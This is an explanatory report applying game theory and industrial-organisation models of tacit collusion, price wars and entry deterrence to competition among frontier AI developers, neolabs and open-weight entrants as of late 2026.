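# Bargaining and coordination among rival AI developers facing new entrants

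## Rival AI developers, new entrants and the basic ideas

Frontier developers are the companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the highest capability available. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and each can usually gain by moving faster or charging less than the others. Yet all of them may do better if they all hold back from certain moves, such as starting a price war or releasing a model that nobody yet knows how to control. This restraint is called tacit coordination if it rests only on each firm's expectation of how the others will react, and an explicit agreement if the firms arrange it by talking and making promises. Both are fragile because an incumbent (a developer already established at the frontier) can defect, or break the restraint for its own gain, and an entrant (a developer that newly reaches the market or the frontier) was never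 party to the arrangement.

### The industry in December 2026

Three American companies lead AI development. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third on a general index of model ability in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and Google priced it 25% below its predecessor per unit of text. The fast releases and the price cut suggest that Google is not holding back.

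The followers are some months behind, though the exact gap depends on how it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared proprietary models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

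Other comparisons give a longer lag. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier across dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar lag in cybersecurity skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says the gap could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened access to advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy. These figures compare only released models. As Raschka points out, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap is probably larger.

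### Kinds of entrant

New entrants bring different resources, which affect what they can disrupt. A well-funded newcomer brings money and computing power from another business. Amazon, which published Ergo on December 1, is the closest current example. Such a company can sell at a loss for years, which threatens prices first, and later the pace of development if it spends enough to reach the frontier.

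Breakaway teams, known as "neolabs", bring people who know how an incumbent works. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded within two years. They had raised a total of $23 billion, though fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Among the best known are Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The newest large one is Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started it in August with three other Google veterans, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, names Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors, so an incumbent may also buy a share in a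 rival founded by its former staff.

Even with money and talent, a new company is unlikely to become a frontier developer quickly. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when each of six neolabs would first have a frontier model, defined roughly as one among the top five on a recognized index. Its central dates run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, the company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. These dates are highly uncertain. Discovery Loop's central date is January 2038, but its range runs from June 2029 to never, and FutureSearch made the forecast before Discovery Loop had closed its funding round. Breakaway teams could one day change the pace of development or set stricter or laxer safety standards, but on these estimates they are a distant threat to the leaders.

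Low-cost copyists rely mainly on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They avoid much of the expense of original research and can undercut the company that paid for it. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those developers deny this.

Open-weight publishers also push prices down, whether or not they have copied anything. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earns its revenue. In their view, no one used DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, for valuable work. If open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, customers may start to treat all models as interchangeable,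 and the frontier developers' margins would collapse.

Publishing a model's weights also affects safety standards. A company that sells access to a model can change its safeguards or withdraw it, but a company that publishes the weights cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese developers publish their best models, and expects any worrying capabilities of the strongest American model to reach China about six months later. If that is right, incumbents who withhold a dangerous capability only delay its spread by about six months.

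State-backed firms have a backer with aims other than profit. DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes new national AI funds, commitments of hundreds of billions of yuan, and capital that keeps flowing to companies with no clear path to profitability. A price war may not deter such a firm. The firm's larger effect may be on the pace of AI development, because foreign governments treat its progress as their rival's progress. The kinds of entrant also overlap. DeepSeek publishes open weights, has state money, and is among the companies that American developers suspect of copying.

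### Protecting profit and preventing unsafe development

Incumbents may want to restrain entrants for both commercial and safety reasons. Cheap substitutes reduce what incumbents can charge. A developer that slows down to test its models also does little for the world's safety if an entrant continues at full speed and takes the lead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the safety argument in the 2026 debate over "pacing", which means letting AI capabilities advance only as fast as safety does. He wrote that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Qian quotes and criticizes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. By Amodei's reasoning, export controls on chips and measures against distillation give developers more time to be cautious. But these measures also protect Anthropic's revenue, and would do so even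 if nobody at the company cared about safety.

Outsiders often cannot tell the motives apart, because either one would lead a company to lobby for a restriction or block a copyist. If the company said how large a lead is enough, outsiders could check whether it slows down once it has that lead. Qian asked people in Washington for such a figure and got no clear answer. A restraint that costs the incumbent money without hindering its competitors would be better evidence of its motives. A company, or even one person, can also have both motives.

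### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Whether restraint can last depends on what each developer expects the others to do, and game theory is the mathematical study of such problems. A game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants are called players, and a payoff is a number for how well a player does under a given combination of choices, with higher numbers being better. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may still be bad for everyone. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice in every round, so each can respond to what the others did before.

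*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a small model that contains both games at issue here. The players are two countries, but they could also be two developers. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for people in most economically or militarily relevant tasks. The winner receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

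A player who accelerates against a restrained rival thus raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The type of game depends on which amount is larger. If A is 22, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone raises expected winnings by 0.25 × 20 = 5. With c at 3, the payoffs are as follows, with Developer 1's first in each cell.

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
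| **Developer 1 holds back** | 12, 12 | 4, 14 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 14, 4 | 9, 9 |

If Developer 2 holds back, Developer 1 gets 14 by racing and 12 by holding back. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 9 by racing and 4 by holding back. Developer 1 therefore does better by racing whatever Developer 2 does. The same is true for Developer 2, so both race and get 9 each, although each would get 12 if both held back. This game is called a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the research organization RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects, interrogated separately, who each do better by betraying the other.

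Now let c be 8 and leave everything else alone.

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 12, 12 | −1, 9 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 9, −1 | 4, 4 |

If its rival holds back, Developer 1 now does best by holding back too, because it gets 12 instead of 9. If its rival races, Developer 1 still does best by racing, because it gets 4 instead of −1. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first. This is an assurance game, which other authors call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

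### Which game is the AI race?

People who favor racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma in which it is better to be ahead whatever China or a competitor does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that view in a payoff table and then reject it. They argue that racing raises several risks for the racer and that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize. Both points would move the payoffs in the first table towards those in the second. They also argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, which a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

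In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the same view using its own assumptions. The case for a race between states assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would let its owner overpower any other state. But a system that strong could also destroy its owner if control failed, and a rival might start a war to stop it. The racing states therefore face a huge shared danger, which makes the race an assurance game. The argument is persuasive for this extreme case, but less so for companies deciding on an ordinary product, because the danger is smaller and a company may count only the harm it would suffer itself.

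Repetition makes it harder to tell which of the two games applies. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players have no reason to hold back in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Without a known end, the threat of later retaliation can make restraint worthwhile. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that the repeated dilemma may then have payoffs closer to those of a stag hunt, which is easier to solve.

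A single round of the experimental race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits neither table. Two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players only 1 each, so both do better when both play unsafe. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the race. Over all rounds, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would do better to play safe, even though unsafe play is tempting in every round.

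"The AI race" is probably several games at once. Price cutting carries little shared danger and looks like a prisoner's dilemma among sellers. Developing a system that might escape control looks more like an assurance game, at least to developers who believe in the danger. Nobody has measured the gains or the harms, so two developers in the same race may sincerely disagree about which game they are in.

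### Why distrust is enough to start a race

In an assurance game, both sides want the same outcome, but they may not reach it because holding back alone is the worst result. Suppose that, in the second table, Developer 1 believes its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 12q − (1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 9q + 4(1 − q). Holding back is better only if q is above 5/8, or 62.5%. If Developer 1 is only 60% sure its rival will hold back, it will race, though it would much prefer that both held back.

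In this model, the required level of trust is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost, here 5 divided by 8. If the cost rises to 20, trust of 25% is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse the race, the less certainty each side needs, so inspecting a rival's conduct can be useful even if it is imperfect. If the cost falls below 5, the required trust exceeds 100% and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, in which no assurance helps.

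Distrust can also reinforce itself, leading developers to race even if neither is greedy or reckless. Developer 1 may be sure that its rival wants restraint but still suspect that the rival's confidence in Developer 1 is below 62.5%. It will then expect the rival to race, and its own best reply is to race too.

More players make the condition harder to meet. As a rough extension of the second table, suppose one racing developer is enough to spoil the restraint, and each rival independently holds back with 90% probability. With four rivals, the chance that all hold back is about 66%, just above the required level. With a fifth, it falls to about 59% and racing becomes the better choice, even though the newcomer is as reliable as the others.

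## Theory: why a few rivals may hold back without an agreement

Economists have studied tacit coordination mainly among sellers who keep their prices high, and they usually call it "tacit collusion". Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues note in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003) that "tacit coordination" would be a better term legally, because the firms need not communicate. The reasoning also applies to other moves that help one firm at its rivals' expense, such as hiring away their staff or releasing a model early.

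### The critical discount factor

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and split a total profit of 1 per period as long as all of them hold back, so each earns 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost, and no firm earns a profit from then on. The rivals are following a trigger strategy, a plan to hold back while others do and to compete hard once someone defects.

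Whether this threat works depends on how much a firm values later profit. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a profit of 1 in the next period. Holding back forever is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / [n(1 − δ)]

and defecting is worth 1. Holding back is therefore at least as good as defecting if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The critical discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Restraint is harder with more firms because each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others. For the same reason, the firm with the smallest share is the most tempted to defect. A firm with share s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to hold back. The size of the total profit makes no difference, because it raises the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation by the same proportion.

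A defector does better if its rivals are slow to notice. Suppose that it keeps the whole profit for k periods before they respond. It then earns 1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹, which equals (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and the condition for restraint becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three firms and a detection lag of two periods, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.82, because δ² must be at least 2/3. The table gives the critical discount factor for other cases.

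| Firms | Rivals respond after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

If firms discounted the future only because of interest, these conditions would be easy to meet. At 10% interest a year, three firms could sustain restraint even if a defection went unseen for four years. The risk that a firm will lose its position before the later profits arrive is a more serious problem. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if an outside innovator wipes out the incumbents with probability ρ in each period, the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − ρ). Market growth makes restraint easier to sustain because there is more future profit to lose. If the market grows at a rate g and no new firms join, the discount factor is in effect multiplied by 1 + g.

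Both effects are likely to be large in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the incumbents have an even chance of being displaced in any year, and ignore interest and growth. Two developers could then keep holding back with a detection lag of up to one year, three with a lag of up to seven months, and five with a lag of just under four months. If the market doubled every year, growth would cancel out the risk of displacement. Whether restraint is feasible therefore depends more on how secure developers think their positions are than on how patient they are in general.

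The formula also assumes that any firm can serve the whole market, which a developer short of computing power cannot do. Brock and Scheinkman (1981), in *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, studied firms with limited capacity. If the industry can produce only slightly more than a monopolist would sell, a price war barely lowers prices, so the threat of one does little to deter price-cutting. Additional firms add capacity to punish a firm that undercuts the others, so up to a point they can make restraint easier. Beyond that point, the usual effect dominates, and smaller market shares make restraint harder. A shortage of chips could therefore weaken the threat that keeps prices up, though it would also limit how many customers a price-cutter could take.

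### Focal points

If the discount factor is high enough, firms can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, but they still have to settle on one without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate can often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out as the natural choice.

Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they could arrange nothing in advance. Many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. Noon is no better than eleven o'clock, except that each person expects the other to think of it. Unlike two strangers who want to meet, rival firms have conflicting interests. But *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes Schelling's hypothesis that rational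 players can often agree without communication even when their interests partly conflict. For example, suppose two people each claim part of $100 and get nothing if their claims total more than $100. Each would like more than half, but $50 is the obvious claim.

For firms, the focal point may be the current price, a round number or whatever the largest seller charges, and it need not be the most profitable choice. In Harrington's *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (2011), firms all understand that they will match a price increase, but they have no shared understanding of who should go first or how high to go. Prices settle below the best level the firms could have sustained. Firms that cannot talk may therefore restrain themselves less than they would like.

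Some subjects have no obvious focal point. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) contrasts lobbying for favorable legislation, where rivals may easily see what is best for all of them, with choosing research directions, where the options are "nebulous". By this reasoning, AI developers should find it easier to coordinate on lobbying than on which capabilities to leave undeveloped.

Rivals may also disagree about what counts as breaking the restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether firms with different products would avoid only price cuts or quality improvements too. This is a particular problem in AI, because a developer that offers a better model at the old price gives customers more for their money, just as a price cut would.

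### Stigler and secret price cuts

Even if rivals know which price to settle on, each would gain by secretly charging less. Stigler treated this as a problem of detecting discounts. Suppose rivals have a probability p of hearing about any one discount. If a firm gives discounts to m customers, the probability that rivals hear of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1%, they have a 63% chance of finding out when 100 customers get a discount, and are almost certain to find out when 1,000 do. Firms can therefore maintain a common price for many small buyers while secretly undercutting each other for a few large ones. In AI, a common price should be easier to maintain for subscriptions than for contracts that developers negotiate with large companies.

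Firms that don't hear directly about a rival's price cut have to infer it from their own sales. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000 rounds instead of the expected 300 will conclude that the die is unfair. Similarly, a firm that loses a few more customers than usual cannot tell whether a rival has cut its prices.

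Stigler calculated how much business a firm could gain by secretly cutting prices before its rivals became suspicious. In one example, ten firms have 100 customers between them, and each customer has a 90% chance of buying again from the same firm. The price-cutter could take up to 5.4% of its own normal sales from each rival, or about 50% in total. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the limit would fall to about 29%. Secret cuts are harder to detect if customers switch often or if many are new, since no firm can tell whether a new customer would otherwise have chosen it. Both conditions are common in young industries. Published usage figures would help rival AI developers detect discounts, but only if the figures were recent and broken down by developer.

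Stigler also compared profits across 17 industries and found that they seemed to rise with concentration only where the four largest firms had more than about 80% of output. He considered the evidence fairly favorable to the theory but not strong support for it. Even so, the result suggests that a few leading firms may not hold back if smaller firms together have a substantial share of the market.

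### Green and Porter's price wars

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that cannot tell whether a low price is due to a rival's cheating or to weak demand. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price but not its rivals' output, and demand changes randomly. The firms restrict their output until the price falls below a set level, called the trigger price. They then compete normally for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces gains at once, but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger and set off a period of normal competition.

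In the model, no firm cheats, and every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They still start a price war because if they forgave low prices, cheating would become profitable and the restraint would collapse. These wars are therefore not quite bad luck mistaken for cheating, as people often describe them.

Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version with two firms. In each period, demand disappears with probability μ, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has disappeared or its rival has undercut it. Even if the firms threaten a permanent price war, restraint requires

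δ ≥ 1 / [2(1 − μ)].

If μ, the probability of bad luck, is 25%, the critical discount factor is 0.67, so this much uncertainty makes restraint as hard to sustain as a third firm would. If μ is above 50%, restraint is impossible. When the discount factor is well above the critical value, a temporary war is enough to sustain restraint, but it must last longer if μ is higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, the war must last two periods if μ is 10% and four if μ is 30%.

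Occasional price wars may therefore be part of a working arrangement rather than a sign that coordination has failed. Green and Porter thought that American railroads in the 1880s fitted their model, and Porter's estimates imply about one price war a year, lasting roughly ten weeks. But the railroads had a cartel, and Green and Porter say that such a complex scheme would more naturally come from an explicit agreement. The railroad case is weaker evidence that firms could arrive at the same scheme without one.

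AI developers would face the same uncertainty. A developer whose sales fall may have lost customers to a rival's secret discounts or to a free open-weight model. If developers relied on such a scheme, they would have to cut prices in either case, or secret discounts would go unpunished.

### Mutual forbearance across markets

Large companies often compete in several markets. A company that attacks a rival in one market may face retaliation in another, where it has more to lose. Economists use the term "mutual forbearance" for rivals avoiding attacks on each other for this reason. They commonly trace the idea to Edwards (1955), in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power*.

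*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when meeting the same rivals in several markets helps firms cooperate. It doesn't help if the firms and markets are identical. A firm that meets the same rivals in ten identical markets can defect in all ten at once. Its gain is then ten times as large, but so is its loss from retaliation, so the critical discount factor stays the same.

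Meeting in more than one market can help firms hold back if the markets differ, because they may have more than enough reason to hold back in one market and too little in another. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example in which two firms are alone in market A and face a third firm in market B. All three have a discount factor of 0.6, which is above the 0.5 needed for restraint in market A but below the 0.67 needed in market B. The two firms let the third have 40% of market B, just enough to stop it from defecting, and take 30% each. If each market yields a total profit of 1 per period, each of the two earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 per period, which is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2 in total. Defecting in both markets would also bring 2, so restraint just holds in both.

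Firms can also hold back by staying out of each other's markets. Byford and Gans's *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (2014) describes a cartel that sustains its agreement this way. One AI developer might concentrate on coding tools and another on consumer assistants, each knowing that entering the other's market would invite entry into its own. An outsider would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary specialization.

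Owning part of a competitor also gives a company a reason to hold back, because the company bears part of any loss it causes that competitor. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, for example, so it has slightly less reason to undercut the new company.

All of these mechanisms tend to preserve an industry's existing structure. The largest firm remains the largest because any rival that tried to overtake it would provoke retaliation. Stigler defined perfect collusion as a state where no buyer voluntarily changes sellers. But stable market shares can also result from loyal customers or evenly matched competitors, so they don't prove that firms are holding back.

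### Moves that AI rivals could treat as provocations

The theory suggests that restraint is easiest when rivals can notice a defection quickly, respond in kind, and undo the defector's gain. AI developers' moves vary in all three respects.

Rivals can see a cut in a published price within hours and match it almost as quickly. The company that cut first would gain little, so restraint should be comparatively easy. Negotiated discounts are much easier to hide. Even a published cut can be hard to interpret. When Google priced Gemini 4 Neon below its predecessor, rivals could have seen the lower price as an attack or as a sign that the model cost less to run.

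A hiring raid is also hard to hide, because the raided company sees its staff leave and can make offers of its own. But it may be unsure whether there was a raid, since people leave for many reasons. The raider may also keep its gain, because the new employees bring knowledge that their former employer cannot take back. Restraint is weaker still when the prizes are large and infrequent. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the American government bought vaccines in bulk because this gave sellers more to gain from undercutting each other on each contract and made them wait longer to retaliate. Recruiting a whole research team is similarly tempting.

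Cutting off access means no longer letting a rival, or a company that depends on one's models, use them, and the target notices immediately. Unlike a general price war, this can hurt one company without reducing everyone else's profits, so it may be more useful as a punishment than as a way to get ahead. In one European competition case, shipping companies were similarly accused of targeting a single competitor by chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with its ships. Cutting off access is a weak threat, however, if the target can easily switch to another model.

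Early releases are probably the hardest to restrain. A developer may prepare one in secret for months, and rivals then need time to catch up. The developer may also win customers who stay with it, so later retaliation recovers little. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same problem with factories, where a firm that has built irreversible capacity presents its competitors with a fait accompli. But they add that irreversibility matters less if demand is growing fast, because firms will soon need to build again and rivals can retaliate then. Frequent new generations of AI models could give rivals similar chances to respond, unless one release put its developer permanently ahead.

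### Wiseman's counter-result

In all the models so far, a price war costs firms money but never drives any of them out of the market. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) allows firms to go bankrupt and leave for good. Each firm's financial strength changes randomly over time, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. Under certain conditions, very patient firms start a price war almost immediately and fight until at most one is left.

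Suppose two firms sell the same product and total profit is 1 per period, whether one or both are in business. The currently stronger firm has a 60% chance of winning a price war. If it is very patient, the losses during the war hardly matter, so it can secure an average profit of about 0.6 by attacking. But if both firms survive, the weaker one will eventually become the stronger and be able to secure 0.6 too. They cannot both receive 0.6 out of a total of 1, so the firm that is ahead attacks before it loses its advantage.

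The weaker firm would promise its rival 60% of the profit forever to avoid a war, but the promise is worthless because the firm would break it as soon as it became stronger. Wiseman notes that firms could avoid war if they could commit to future prices. In this setting, a binding agreement could prevent a war that tacit coordination cannot.

War is unavoidable among n patient firms if a firm's chance of winning when it is strongest, multiplied by the monopoly profit, exceeds 1/n of what the firms could earn together. This condition may not hold if their products differ. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms with different products earn twice as much together as either could alone, so even a firm certain to win a war would earn no more than an equal share of their joint profit. AI developers whose models suit different customers are therefore safer from each other than developers whose models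 are interchangeable.

The result also requires that a price war can eliminate a rival. Price wars could not eliminate American railroads in the 1880s, because courts relieved bankrupt lines of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. An AI developer backed by a rich parent company or a state may also be hard to eliminate, while one that depends on its next funding round is more vulnerable. Wiseman suggests that the model may suit new industries in which entry requires a large capital investment, and frontier AI is such an industry.

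One such fight was a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. The Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed. But in many industries, several firms have coexisted for a long time. Wiseman explains this by saying that real firms are not perfectly patient, or that they face possible entrants.

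When firms have limited patience, more patience can make holding back easier or harder, because a more patient firm places more value on both continued cooperation and a future monopoly. The number of firms has no simple effect either. In one example, two or four firms can hold back but three cannot.

Wiseman extends the result beyond prices to any contest that a player can end on terms that depend on its current strength. Patient players will end the contest early if each will at some point be in a strong position and the amounts they could secure at those points add up to more than cooperation can provide. An AI developer that could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one would have the same reason to act before the lead disappeared.

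The possibility of entry can make restraint easier in this model. A newcomer may be willing to challenge a single surviving firm because it has a reasonable chance of winning the price war, but its chance is much smaller against several incumbents who would all fight it together. A monopoly is therefore worth less, since its holder would have to face the next entrant alone, and this gives each incumbent a reason to keep its rivals in business. For patient firms that sell the same product, Wiseman proves that there is an equilibrium in which a large enough group of incumbents charges the monopoly price and nobody enters. Other equilibria, some with lower prices, may exist in the same market, so the threat of entry does not guarantee restraint.

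## Theory: why newcomers are hard to keep out

In most models, the possibility of entry makes it harder for incumbents to hold back from competing, though in Wiseman's model, where firms can go bankrupt, it may help them do so. Incumbents raise their profits by holding back, and high profits attract firms that never agreed to the restraint. In *Noncooperative Behavior by a Cartel as an Entry-Deterring Signal*, a potential entrant is unsure how profitable the market will be after it enters, and it is more likely to enter when the incumbents earn more. The incumbents therefore compete harder than they otherwise would, giving up part of the gain from restraint to make their market look less attractive.

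A growing market is especially hard to protect. Growth makes restraint easier for a fixed number of firms, but it also helps a newcomer recover the cost of entry. A European court relied partly on this point in 2002, when it overturned a ban on the merger of two British tour operators, Airtours and First Choice. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) recounts the court's finding that competitors could easily step in if the large operators restricted supply. The evidence on growth is mixed. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, 2014) cites one study in which collusion was easier to sustain in markets with moderate growth than in stagnant or fast-growing ones. If that pattern is general, the rapid growth of AI does not favor restraint.

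### Fighting or admitting a newcomer

Incumbents who expect a newcomer can threaten to fight it, offer it a place in their arrangement, or stop restraining competition when it arrives. Vasconcelos's model has two incumbents and one potential entrant. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts. The table shows each firm's profit per period, on a scale where a monopolist would earn 36.

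| Firms in the market | All hold back | All compete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |

Joseph Harrington's 1989 model shows how fighting could work. The incumbents treat a newcomer like a defector and threaten to punish it so severely that entry would be unprofitable. If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out, and the incumbents go on earning 18 each without having to fight. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues find that this is the best outcome for the incumbents, but that all of them must settle on the same extreme punishment.

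Friedman and Thisse (1994), in *Sustainable collusion in oligopoly with free entry*, studied a less hostile response, in which the newcomer at first earns little more than it would under open competition and its share then grows until it is a full partner. Incumbents prefer this to admitting the newcomer as an equal from the start, because they keep more of the profit for longer and the newcomer has less reason to enter quickly. But a newcomer with a small share has more reason to break the arrangement. An AI start-up that agreed to the incumbents' release schedule while it was still small would have the same reason to break that agreement.

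Vasconcelos assumes that the incumbents admit the newcomer as an equal immediately, partly because a newcomer under attack could report the colluding firms to the competition authorities. Admission cuts each incumbent's profit from 18 to 12. If the incumbents instead stop colluding once the newcomer arrives, each of the three firms earns only 9, but the newcomer expects this and enters later. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues show that incumbents prefer this response to immediate admission if the delay is long enough.

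### Defecting before the newcomer arrives

Two incumbents earn 16 each when they compete, while three firms earn only 12 each when they hold back. An incumbent may therefore prefer a price war that excludes the newcomer to holding back alongside it, and a price war can keep the newcomer away for a time.

The length of the delay depends on how fast the market grows. In these models, the newcomer enters once its profit for a period would exceed what it could save by paying the entry cost a period later. If it expects a profit of 9 instead of 12 per period in a market of a given size, it waits until the market is a third larger. That takes about three periods if the market grows by 10% per period.

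In the last period before the newcomer is due, an incumbent can hold back or defect. If it holds back, it earns 18 in this period and 12 in each later one. If it defects, it earns 20.25 at once, then 16 in each of three periods of competition with the other incumbent, and 9 in each period after the newcomer arrives. Growth raises all the later figures, which has the same effect as a higher discount factor. With a growth-adjusted discount factor of 0.8, defecting is the better choice, worth about 70 in total against 66 for holding back. If the factor is 0.9, the incumbent does better by holding back, which is worth 126, than by defecting, which is worth about 118.

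The break-even point in this example is about 0.86. After entry, the three firms need a discount factor of only 0.57 to sustain full restraint. So the two incumbents may be unable to hold back before entry even though all three firms could afterwards. Vasconcelos proves that, under some conditions, the incumbents cannot sustain even partial restraint before entry. If restraint will fail in the last period before entry, it also fails in every earlier period, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

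This result depends on how firms punish a defection. In Vasconcelos's model, the incumbents compete from then on. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues consider a much harsher punishment, in which firms flood the market, imposing losses on the defector that cancel all its future profits, and then hold back again. The defector then gains nothing by delaying the newcomer. The required factor falls to about 0.16 before entry and 0.25 after it, so restraint is easier before the newcomer arrives. But firms that cannot talk would find it hard to coordinate on such a scheme, and returning to ordinary competition is simpler. Vasconcelos's result is therefore probably the better guide to tacit coordination.

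AI developers gain less from delay if their market is growing very fast. If the market doubled every year, a newcomer would wait only about five months for it to grow by a third.

A newcomer can also undermine restraint if nobody can delay it. *When Does New Entry Deter Collusion* (Simpson, 1994), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, treats expected entry as the end of a repeated game. Restraint is hard to sustain if few rounds remain, and a round lasts as long as rivals need to discover a defection and respond. In one example, entry is four years away, but firms need two years to discover that a rival is secretly developing a better product. Only two rounds remain, so restraint on research would probably fail at once. In another, entry is 18 months away, but firms see one another's prices every month and have many chances to respond. The same newcomer could end AI developers' restraint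 on secret research years before it ended their restraint on published prices.

### Deterrence as a shared burden

Keeping a newcomer out benefits every incumbent, including those that did nothing to help. Suppose three incumbents earn 30 each, and a fourth firm would reduce this to 22.5 each. The incumbents could keep it out by spending a total of 15, perhaps on a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign. This would save each of them 7.5, or 22.5 altogether, so the group would come out ahead. But no single incumbent will pay 15 to save 7.5, so the newcomer enters.

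The problem is less severe if the incumbents can split the cost. If each of the other two pays 5, the third gains 7.5 by adding the last 5. All three paying is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is nobody paying, since a single contribution of 5 achieves nothing. Kovenock and Roy (2005), in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, describe the second outcome as a coordination failure. Earlier economists had often ruled it out, arguing that firms would talk informally and choose the better equilibrium. That may be reasonable for companies that meet regularly, but firms that coordinate tacitly don't have such talks.

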